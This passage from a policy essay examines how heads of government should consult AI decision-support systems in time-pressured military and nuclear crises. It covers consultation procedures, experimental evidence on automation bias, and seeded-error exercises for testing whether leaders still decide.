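The negative figure means that the opponent acts before the staff have finished. Buying the software gives the leader 30 more minutes whatever the opponent does, so both governments will probably buy it. But if both use it to act sooner, each leader is back to 10 minutes, now with a briefing that people have had less time to check. If both keep to their old timing, each has 40 minutes.

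Whether governments use the time AI saves to deliberate or to act sooner depends on how much they gain by moving first. If they gain a lot, as when one side can destroy the other's aircraft on the ground, each will be tempted to act sooner and will expect the other to do the same. Forces that can survive a first strike reduce this temptation, so the argument for using AI to gain time is strongest in countries that already have them. The opponent's AI also can't shorten a physical deadline, such as the flight time of a missile already launched.

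### What a state can do alone

Some of these measures work whatever the opponent does. A government can, on its own, build survivable forces, give up launch under attack, require consultation before first use and fix the time of a decision in advance. It should start with these because it can adopt them in peacetime and doesn't have to trust a rival to keep a promise in a crisis. They also make later agreements easier to accept, since a country that doesn't fear a first strike loses less if its opponent cheats.

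Measures that need a partner differ in how much harm cheating would do. Suppose a measure is worth *G* if the opponent keeps to it and costs *L* if the opponent cheats. It is worth having if the chance *p* that the opponent keeps to it satisfies

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

A hotline does little harm if the other side stays silent. If the possible gain is 10 and the possible loss is 1, a hotline is worth having when the opponent would use it honestly more than about one time in eleven. A joint freeze on mobilisation may also bring a gain of 10, but the loss might be 40 if the opponent secretly continues mobilising. The government would then need to be more than 80 per cent sure that the opponent would comply. Inspectors or satellites can make such an agreement acceptable by making cheating less likely and by revealing it before it does much harm.

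This is a reason to begin with communication channels and notices, even between governments that distrust each other. However, a hotline can do more harm than expected if a reassuring lie leads a leader to delay a necessary response. Officers should therefore keep checking their own sensors while they wait for a reply.

De-alerting falls between the two groups. A country with enough submarines can, on its own, take some silo missiles off alert and invite its opponent to follow, as George H. W. Bush did in 1991. A country without enough submarines should first obtain a verifiable agreement or buy weapons that would survive an attack, so that its leaders don't have to launch quickly.

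## Arranging the consultation so that the leader still decides

However much time a government manages to gain, the leader eventually has to consult the AI system in whatever is left. The order in which people speak then matters. A workable consultation has five steps:

1. The leader or a deputy records a first view.
2. The system answers.
3. The deputy names the differences between the two.
4. Somebody argues against the recommendation.
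5. The leader decides and states the reasons.

Experiments support the early steps better than the later ones, and nobody has tested the whole sequence on a head of government.

### Recording a first view

Before anyone reads out the system's answer, the leader writes down a preferred option, the main reason for it and how sure they are. In the convoy example, the note could be "Stop it at sea, because fighting in the city would be worse; fairly sure", which takes less than a minute to write. If the leader is out of reach, or has no view on a technical question, a deputy or the responsible officer writes the note. The group then still has a judgement made without the system's answer, though it isn't the leader's.

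Looking at the problem first protected people under time pressure in the experiments by Rieger and Manzey and by Swaroop and colleagues, but it has limits. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. In one condition, people saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own. The AI was right 92.5 per cent of the time. People's final answers were right 93.2 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than when the AI's answer appeared alongside the photographs.

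Judging from the figures, when the AI contradicted people, they rejected about 41 per cent of its correct answers and accepted about 16 per cent of its wrong ones. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still rejected much of the good advice.

The method also missed mistakes that the person and the AI shared. In about a quarter of the cases in which the AI was wrong, people had already made the same mistake, so no disagreement alerted them to it. Similarly, if a leader wrongly assumed that the convoy's escort would not fire, and the AI's advice was based on the same assumption, the two would agree. Staff should therefore examine the AI's answer even when it matches the leader's.

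The leader should keep the note private at first, because advisers may adjust their advice to match it. Nobody should type it into the AI system either. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on how people use such advice, warns that an AI adviser that caters to a decision-maker's preferences can create an echo chamber.

### Prompts that force people to think

Recording a first view is what designers call a *cognitive forcing function*, a device that interrupts people before they simply accept an answer. Others make people wait for the answer or ask for it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested such devices on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases.

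| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly in all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing functions reduced the harm from wrong advice, but people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people did slightly worse with forcing functions when the AI was right, at roughly 67 per cent compared with 72. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that forcing functions make people rely less on correct answers. A leader might accept that trade-off if following bad advice would do far more harm than ignoring good advice.

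On a stricter measure, which also required people to choose the best replacement for the ingredient, the improvement was clear only among those who enjoy demanding thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements about whether psychiatric patients would be violent. This failure deserves some weight because predicting violence is closer to a leader's problem than choosing ingredients is.

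### One recommendation, ranked options or analysis

The system can give a single recommendation, a ranked list of options, or an analysis without a recommendation. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not settle which form commanders should get. The directive does not cover software that presents ranked courses of action, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

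The lengths in this table are examples, and the reading times assume 250 words a minute.

| Output | Length | Reading time | Effect on independent judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation with a reason | 100 words | Under half a minute | Easiest to adopt unexamined, and hides the alternatives |
| Three ranked options | 600 words | About 2½ minutes | Invites comparison, but favours the top option and hides any the system left out |
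| Analysis without a recommendation | 1,200 words | About 5 minutes | Leaves the weighing to the leader, though the choice of facts can still steer it |

The leader needs time to weigh the advice as well as read it. If weighing three options takes another 5 minutes and weighing a full analysis takes another 10, the totals are about 8 and 15 minutes. The single recommendation takes half a minute only if the leader skips the weighing. To check it properly, the leader would need much of what is in the full analysis.

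One experiment gives a reason to have AI provide information rather than instructions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. When a biased AI recommended what to do, they called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged a risk of violence, the bias did not affect their decisions.

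*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that withholding the recommendation pushes people to consider different options and trade-offs, but notes that the supporting information often still explains only the machine's preferred answer. A useful analysis for a leader would give the evidence for and against every option, including doing nothing.

A leader who has hours to decide can ask the AI for an analysis first and a recommendation later. If there are only minutes, the best compromise is probably a short comparison of two or three options that people have already reviewed, listed in an order that staff set beforehand.

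### Why a fluent briefing is a hazard

Language models write well whether or not they are right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether somebody earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and some also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

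People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation. The increase was of borderline significance with the persuasive explanation and tapered off with the extremely persuasive one, perhaps because people found the style unconvincing. Having a readable explanation seems to have mattered more than how persuasive it was meant to be.

The explanations did not make people more accurate, apparently because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. That breakdown came from an exploratory analysis, so other researchers need to confirm it. People also took much longer to answer after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, although timing began only once the whole text was on the screen. A persuasive briefing can therefore take up a leader's time without improving the decision.

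A small calculation shows why fluency is dangerous. Suppose a system is right 70 per cent of the time, and its briefings convince the leader in 90 per cent of the cases in which it is right and 30 per cent of those in which it is wrong. When the leader feels convinced, the chance that the system is right is

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.875

If better writing makes wrong briefings just as convincing as right ones, the chance that a convincing briefing is right falls back to 0.7. The leader is convinced more often, but being convinced no longer helps them tell whether a briefing is right.

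Checking the briefing would help, but it takes time. In five experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Good writing does not make the case for an air strike quicker to check. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, extra information did not make up for a short deadline. Staff should therefore limit a short briefing to a few claims that an officer can check in the time available, each with its source and date.

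### Showing how unsure the system is

Showing uncertainty has a better record than giving explanations. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which people made better decisions when they saw a prediction with its uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) cites a finding that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced excessive agreement with an AI.

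A percentage helps only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that events the system gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Forecasters can check calibration for storms, but nobody can check it for nuclear crises, so a precise figure there may falsely reassure a leader.

An estimate is more useful if the system also shows what it depends on. For example, the system might put the chance of stopping the convoy peacefully at 70 per cent if the escort has no orders to fire and 20 per cent if it does. Reading out both numbers takes a few seconds, and the leader can then see that finding out about the orders matters more than refining the overall figure.

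### Consulting several AI systems

A leader could also ask several AI systems for advice. Tsuchiya and Baba had 260 people make 50 predictions each about a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether somebody would want a second date. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70 per cent of the time, and then answered again.

Accuracy was higher with three AIs than with one, rising from about 71 to 74 per cent in the income task and from 64 to 68 per cent in the dating task, but the difference was not significant in the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task. When the five split three to two, people were no more accurate after reading the advice than before, and they often became less confident.

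With three AIs, whether they all agreed made a large difference. The table covers cases where a person's first answer contradicted most of the AIs.

| Task | Accepted a correct majority: all agree | One dissents | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: all agree | One dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

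A unanimous panel often led people to abandon correct answers. A single dissenter made them much more likely to keep their own answer, but also led them to reject good advice more often. Showing the leader a dissenting system therefore encourages them to think independently but doesn't guarantee a correct decision.

Agreement between AI systems is stronger evidence when the systems make different mistakes. If three systems are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, they are unanimously right in 34.3 per cent of cases (0.7³) and unanimously wrong in 2.7 per cent (0.3³), so unanimous advice is right about 93 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, unanimous advice is right only 70 per cent of the time. Language models have overlapping training, so they fall somewhere in between, and a leader has no way of knowing where.

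Each extra system also adds a briefing to read. Participants took about 50 minutes for 50 simple cases, but a leader would need several minutes for each additional answer. Staff should therefore consult two or three systems only when hours are available. The deputy can then report how the answers split and the reason given for the dissenting one.

### Naming the differences and arguing against the answer

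The deputy should state the main difference between the leader's choice and the system's advice in one sentence: "You would blockade the port because the escort might fire, but the advice to stop the convoy at sea assumes it won't." The leader then knows which fact to ask about. If the leader's choice matches the advice, the deputy should name an assumption behind both.

Asking about assumptions has some experimental support. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI had drawn up a plan and a draft. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error. Participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, think about what would happen if a step changed, do both, or do neither.

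People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty plans least often, and those who asked "what if" accepted them most often. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that asking about assumptions works better than asking nothing. Doing both did not help further. Yet participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a leader's feeling that a discussion was useful is weak evidence that it caught any flaws.

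Next, an adviser who did not help prepare the recommendation gives the strongest case against it and proposes an alternative. The evidence for this step is indirect because the dissenter in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment was an AI. Its dissent weakened good advice as well as bad, so the leader should not treat an objection as a veto. The role should rotate, since others may stop listening if the same adviser objects every time. It also helps to ask the adviser for one fact that would change the decision and that an officer could check in time.

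Finally, the leader states the reasons in their own words. This step has the weakest evidence, because people can give a plausible reason for a choice they adopted on trust. But hearing the reasons lets others correct a false premise. If the leader says, "We are stopping it because the escort has no orders to fire," an officer who has just seen an intercepted order can speak up.

### What Georgetown's security centre recommends

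Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) as guidance for commanders who use decision support systems. The paper focuses on decisions such as coordinating units and choosing targets for artillery, so its advice fits a command staff better than a president, whose decisions are usually broader and harder to test.

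They ask commanders to consider three things before using a system: its scope, meaning the situations developers built and tested it for; whether the data support its conclusions; and how well people and the system work together. Scope matters because a model that learned to spot flooded buildings in Houston may fail in Germany, where the landscape looks different.

Predictions about people deserve more suspicion than predictions that follow from physical laws, such as where a missile will land. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting an enemy's next move to predicting an opponent's next play in rock, paper, scissors. More data cannot remove all the uncertainty. They also retell Herodotus's story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and the empire he destroyed was his own. For any recommendation,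 a deputy should ask what result would count as failure.

Commanders should decide when and where staff may use an AI system, and withdraw it if conditions change. The US Navy already does something similar with a gun system that defends ships at close range. The gun can fire by itself, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions.

Probasco and colleagues recommend that training start with study and experiments in safe settings, then combine classes with practical experience. They say operators involved in lethal decisions should pass an examination. CSET also recommends certifying units regularly, appointing an officer responsible for AI in each unit, and recording errors and harm. A president will not take an examination, so the deputy who puts the questions to the system should pass it instead. The president can still take part in trials. CSET's earlier paper *Reducing the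 Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* advises involving senior decision-makers in testing the systems they will rely on.

The strongest cautions concern language models, which can produce confident-sounding falsehoods and made-up justifications that match what the user expects. Probasco and colleagues warn that a tool that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer may be unsuitable for a senior commander who lacks the background to spot its errors. That is a good argument against giving a leader a chatbot to consult alone. They also warn that organisations with faster software can be tempted to make hasty decisions with too few people. These warnings are expert judgement, and CSET did not test whether units that follow them make better decisions.

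### Schedules for ten minutes and 24 hours

These schedules cover deliberation time only.

| Step | Ten minutes | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| First view | Minutes 0–1: the leader notes an option and a reason while the deputy sends the system a question prepared beforehand | Hours 0–1: the leader and each adviser write down their views separately |
| The system's answer | Minutes 1–3: the deputy reads out a comparison of reviewed options, then the recommendation | Hours 1–7: officers check an analysis, the leader and advisers add options, and up to three systems then make recommendations |
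| Differences | Minutes 3–5: the deputy names the largest, and an officer starts checking the fact behind it | Hours 7–9: the deputy circulates a page of differences and shared assumptions |
| Argument against | Minutes 5–7: one adviser speaks | Hours 9–18: the leader sleeps while a small team writes the case against, then hears it |
| Decision and reasons | Minutes 7–9: the leader hears the result of the check, decides and gives a reason in a sentence | Hours 18–21: the leader hears what has changed, decides and dictates the reasons |
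| Reserve | Minutes 9–10 | Hours 21–24 |

The ten-minute version keeps all five steps but leaves out the full analysis, the additional AI systems, most of the fact-checking and the leader's chance to sleep. It works only if staff have already prepared the options and the question and everyone knows their role. The timings are estimates, and each staff should replace them with timings from its own rehearsals.

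The risk with the longer schedule is different: staff have time to keep asking until they get the answer they want. If each rewording of a question independently has a 20 per cent chance of producing a recommendation to strike, five rewordings have a 67 per cent chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). The deputy should report every answer, including the ones staff did not want.

With fewer than ten minutes, staff should shorten the system's answer before dropping the first view or the argument against. If there are five minutes, these three parts could take one minute each, leaving one for the decision and one in reserve. If the leader doesn't have time to hear the answer and question even one assumption behind it, staff should usually leave the system out. The exception is a thoroughly tested system that the leader has agreed in advance to follow within set limits.

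### When there is no time to consult

If a warning arrives too late for any of these steps, the leader can choose an option that people reviewed in peacetime, provided that it has not expired and its assumptions still hold. If there is no such option, the leader can order a *holding action*, a reversible step that leaves a serious choice open after the deadline. For example, ships could follow the convoy, without stopping it, while diplomats contact the government that sent it. A blockade of the port would still be possible later.

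Before the system answers, staff should agree on the holding action that will go ahead if the leader has not decided by the last useful moment. Without such a rule, officers may take the leader's silence as consent to the system's recommendation.

A holding action can also lead to deaths, for instance if troops are under fire and need permission to shoot back. Leaders should delegate such decisions to commanders beforehand, with clear limits. For a suspected nuclear attack on the United States, the holding action is to keep the silo missiles in place while officers protect the president and the lines of communication. The missiles don't have to be launched immediately because the submarines could still retaliate later.

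## Testing whether the leader still decides

A leader can go through all five steps of the consultation and still do what the system recommends every time. The leader may be deferring to the system, or its advice may be good. Suppose the system is right in 19 cases out of 20. Over 20 consultations, a leader with perfect judgement would adopt its advice 19 times, and a leader who never thought about it would adopt it 20 times. Their records would differ by only one decision, and after a real crisis people may never learn which recommendation was wrong.

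To tell these leaders apart, a staff has to know which recommendations are wrong, and the surest way is to plant some. A *seeded error* is a wrong recommendation deliberately inserted in an exercise to see whether people catch it. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) already tests airport X-ray operators in a similar way, by displaying fictional guns and explosives on images of real baggage. According to TSA's page *Covert Testing*, operators can see one of these images at any time, and the agency uses the results to adjust training.

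An airport can collect thousands of results this way, but leaders attend few exercises. Experts may well also dispute whether an air strike is a mistake, while nobody disputes whether a picture shows a bomb.

### Planting a fair error

The organisers should therefore plant errors of fact or arithmetic rather than disputed judgements. In the convoy example, the system might recommend stopping the convoy at sea because two ships can reach it within four hours, while a position report in the same folder shows they are seven hours away. An adviser who compares the two pages will find the mistake in about a minute.

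*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, gives a sensible procedure. The organisers establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy and change one thing. They then compare a neutral condition with one in which they explicitly ask for an audit, and record the time taken.

The audit condition, in which officers know there is a mistake, shows whether a leader could reasonably be expected to find it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that oversight works only if errors are detectable and the overseer can spot them. If the officers in the audit condition cannot find the error, a leader who misses it has not necessarily deferred to the AI. Before using an error in a ten-minute exercise, a staff could require that eight in ten of these officers find it within three minutes.

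The system also has to give good advice before it fails, so that leaders develop some trust in it, as they would in a real one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that did this with 27 radiologists, who believed they were using a new AI product. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

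Twelve errors in 40 is more than a government would tolerate, and people who see that many may start to expect them. But if only one decision in four comes with wrong advice, a staff needs 160 decisions to get 20 with wrong advice at each of two time limits. Running several decisions in each session makes that number easier to reach. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 physicians worked through six cases in 75 minutes. Half could see ChatGPT's unaltered advice, and half could see a version with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 85 per cent and the second 73 per cent.

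Errors planted for an exercise must never reach a working system. In November 1979, a test scenario did reach one and caused a false alarm. Exercises therefore need separate computers, and the organisers should correct every planted error before the participants leave.

### What twenty exercises can show

The exercise has to vary the deadline, which Whyte's simulations with professionals did not do, and some groups have to work without the system. A staff could run 20 exercises in each of four conditions (a short or long deadline, with or without the system) and count how often people choose the option that the wrong advice favours.

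| | Ten minutes | Two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice from the system | 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| No system | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

With wrong advice, hurried groups chose the bad option 75 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent, a difference of 35 percentage points. The usual formula for a 95 per cent interval gives

0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 20) = 0.35 ± 0.29

The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 64 points. The staff can be fairly confident that the short limit did harm, but they can't tell whether the harm was slight or enormous. Halving the width of this range would take four times as many exercises.

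The second row is needed because hurried people make more mistakes even without advice. The wrong advice added 45 points to the error rate in the short exercises (75 minus 30) and 20 points in the long ones (40 minus 20). The system's extra influence under time pressure is therefore 25 points, with an interval from about −14 to 64. Eighty exercises would not be enough to show that haste made people defer more rather than made them worse at the task.

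The staff should also run exercises in which the AI's advice is right. Otherwise a group that rejected everything the system recommended would get a perfect score. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than those of people working alone. Averaging the two kinds of case would have hidden much of both effects.

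### What to record

| Measure | How to take it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of right and of wrong advice, counted separately | Compare the first view, the advice and the final choice | Somebody who already held the wrong view did not get it from the system |
| Weight of advice | Ask for a number, such as the chance that the escort fires, before and after the advice | It has no value if the first estimate equals the advice |
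| Time before accepting | Time the interval from the system's answer to the decision | A long pause may be a distraction |
| Options considered | Count those somebody argued for or against, and mark any the system did not list | People can pad the list |
| Reasons without the screen | Switch it off and ask the leader to explain the choice | Practised speakers can justify almost anything |

Ten of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* got around the first problem by counting only the cases in which the person and the system disagreed at first. This method gives two ratios. The first is the share of people with a wrong initial answer who switched to the system's right one. The second is the share of people with a right initial answer who kept it against wrong advice. If eight leaders start out right and receive wrong advice, and three keep their answers, the second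 ratio is 3/8. Because the method excludes every case of initial agreement, the staff needs still more exercises.

Acceptance times are most informative when they are too short for the leader to have read the advice. Nobody can read a 600-word comparison in 40 seconds, so a leader who accepts one that quickly has relied on its first line or on the person reading it out.

To test whether the leader understands the reasons for a decision, the questioner can change a fact and ask, for example, "If the escort had orders to fire, would you still stop the convoy?" A leader who has thought about the choice should be better able to say what would follow than one who has memorised the summary. Two judges who don't know whether the advice was right should score the answers. This measure is a proposal and has less evidence behind it than the others.

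Organisers should also record which checks people made. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them. An adviser who asks "Are we sure about this?" and hears "Yes" has made the same kind of generic check.

### Borrowing the method of experimental wargames

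Political scientists have run such comparisons with groups. Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a hostile state shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that the aircraft was a drone, and three read that it had carried a crew of four, who died, but the scenarios were otherwise identical. All three teams in the crewed scenario recommended military strikes, while none of the drone teams did.

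Lin-Greenberg counted each team as one observation, since its members had decided together, and considered seven teams too few for statistical inference. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been only a one in 35 chance that the three teams that chose strikes were exactly the three with a dead crew. A handful of games can reveal an effect that strong, but would probably miss a rise in deference from 40 to 60 per cent. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Game of Drones*, compares the method to a drug trial and says that hundreds of games would be ideal. Even a few games provide a record of the discussion. Note-takers wrote down how each team reached its plan, then asked every team the same questions.

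*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) came closer to that ideal, with 580 players in 115 teams over about two years. Each team had four to six players, who took roles such as head of state and defence minister. The organisers randomly gave each team one of four versions of the same crisis, which differed only in whether each side could disable the other's nuclear command network with a cyberattack. The teams had no opponent and made one move in each of two scenarios, so every team faced the same situation and the organisers could compare their plans directly.

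A staff testing AI advice could use the same design and change only the deadline, or only whether the system makes a recommendation. It should first match the groups for experience, then assign them at random. It also has to check that the group without the system doesn't use AI anyway. In the more intense of Schneider and colleagues' scenarios, about 30 per cent of the teams without the cyber weapon still included it in their plans. Officers who are used to an AI system may similarly use a chatbot on their phones.

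A game without an opponent can make the deadline feel artificial, because nothing happens while the players think. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes a naval game that avoids this problem. A human commander received advice from two AI systems, one for attack and one for defence, and had 30 seconds to allocate aircraft while the battle continued. But in this design each player's battle soon differs from everyone else's, so the seeded errors should come early.

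### The few exercises a leader attends

A head of government might face only three errors deliberately planted in AI advice in a year, which is too few to judge how well they catch mistakes. A leader who follows wrong advice 63 per cent of the time would still catch all three about one time in 20 (0.37³), and one who follows it only 37 per cent of the time would miss all three equally often. Evaluators may still learn a good deal about the briefing by asking the leader afterwards why they missed an error.

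Testing deputies can provide a larger sample. If ten deputies each received wrong advice four times at each time limit, there would be 40 results per limit. With the same rates as before, the interval for the difference would narrow to about 15 to 55 points. That calculation treats the results as independent, so the staff should check whether one or two deputies account for most of the failures. Each deputy can face a given crisis for the first time only once, so each crisis should appear equally often with the short and the long limit across the group.

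Exercises with deputies test the arrangement for delivering advice more than they test the leader, but that arrangement is easier to change. If deputies who receive a one-line recommendation accept twice as many of the AI's errors as those who receive a comparison of options, staff can stop giving the leader the one-line version. The leader's own exercises can then serve mainly as practice. Allied governments could pool results from a shared set of exercises, and former leaders could take part, as one former head of state did in the online version of Schneider and colleagues' game.

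### Players who know it is a game

No exercise can reproduce the fear of causing a war. Lin-Greenberg accepts that low stakes and compressed timelines may make players more willing to take risks than they would be in reality. Players may also check the AI's advice less, because nobody will die if they are wrong. But people who know they are being watched may check it more, especially if they suspect a planted error. Because these effects work in opposite directions, the share of errors that people adopt in an exercise is a poor estimate of the share they would adopt in a crisis.

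The difference between short and long exercises is more trustworthy because both groups know they are playing. It would mislead only if that knowledge affected one group more than the other, for instance if players with two hours used the spare time to look for the trick.

Some evidence suggests that players take such games seriously. The economist Thomas Schelling, who planned many wargames for the US government, thought it was hard to be immersed in a scenario without it starting to seem real. In one comparison by Schneider and colleagues, 97.5 per cent of players in an online game answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73 per cent of people who read the same scenario in a survey. This shows that the players were paying attention, but it doesn't show whether they were afraid.

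Organisers can reduce the problem by telling everyone at the start of the year that some exercises will contain errors, without saying which. They can also use the real staff and a copy of the real software, and start some exercises at night. They should not punish people who fail, because a deputy worried about promotion will learn to beat the test.

### Warning signs in real use

Between exercises, a staff can look for signs of deference in its own records.

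*The reasons given for the decision repeat the AI system's wording.* An aide may have copied the text to save time, so the reviewer should compare it with the leader's note of their first view. The copying is more worrying if the note's timestamp is later than the system's answer, or if there is no note.

*Nobody has logged a disagreement.* If a system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and people catch half of those errors, they should disagree with it about once in 20 consultations. The chance of seeing no disagreements in 60 consultations is under 5 per cent (0.95⁶⁰). If none has appeared by then, people may be keeping quiet, since overruling a system that proves right can damage a career. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists this fear among the reasons why operators do not use their formal authority. But a quota for disagreements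 would only lead people to log trivial ones.

*Nobody can say where a deadline came from.* The record should give a source for every deadline. If several are listed only as "required by 18:00", they may be self-imposed.

Calling a system "decision support" is not evidence that people make the decisions. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found that many employers described their recruitment software this way, although often nobody had any meaningful part in the decision. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish regulator AEPD, quotes EU guidelines that treat a decision as fully automated if a person routinely applies the output without any real influence on the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor goes further and recommends presuming that decisions are automated wherever operators rely heavily on recommendations.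 These bodies deal with personal data, not war, but the same presumption would suit a command staff, which would then have to show that people were judging the advice.

### What an outside overseer should see

An overseer could be an inspector with the necessary clearance who reports to a legislative committee. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to test human oversight. A checklist is cheap, but an inspector using one can certify oversight that does not work. Watching whether people catch errors gives real evidence, but it takes expertise and money, and results from one setting may not hold in another. They suggest using a checklist first and testing where it leaves doubt.

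A checklist is not enough for a leader's gravest decisions. It might include an item on whether staff have been trained in the limits of AI, which all the physicians in the ChatGPT trial could have met because they had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, yet about 70 per cent of them did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

The overseer should see the results of every seeded exercise, including the number of runs and any that the organisers abandoned. For real consultations, the file should contain the leader's first view, the exact question put to the system, the system's full answer and version, the source of the deadline, the objections, and the decision with its reasons, all with times. In *Human review*, the ICO also asks organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. It suggests "mystery shopping",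 in which testers give reviewers deliberately misleading information. An overseer should have the power to do the same in an exercise, using an error that the staff have not seen.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives sampling 10 per cent of decision logs as an example. That may suit routine targeting if the overseer picks the sample and includes both rejected and adopted advice, but a leader's own consultations are few enough to read in full. The checklist also recommends periodically testing operators without the system, giving top management refresher training, and reviewing the oversight arrangements whenever the software changes. A new version can make different mistakes, so results from earlier exercises may no longer apply.

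Secrecy will limit who can do this work, as it did when the planners who wrote the first American nuclear war plan kept outsiders away from their war games. The overseer can read the files after the crisis, since an inspector in the room would take up some of the leader's time. But the overseer and the staff should agree beforehand on what result would force a change. They might decide, for example, that if deputies adopt more than a third of the seeded errors in ten-minute exercises, the system may supply only facts, not recommendations, for decisions that must be made that quickly.
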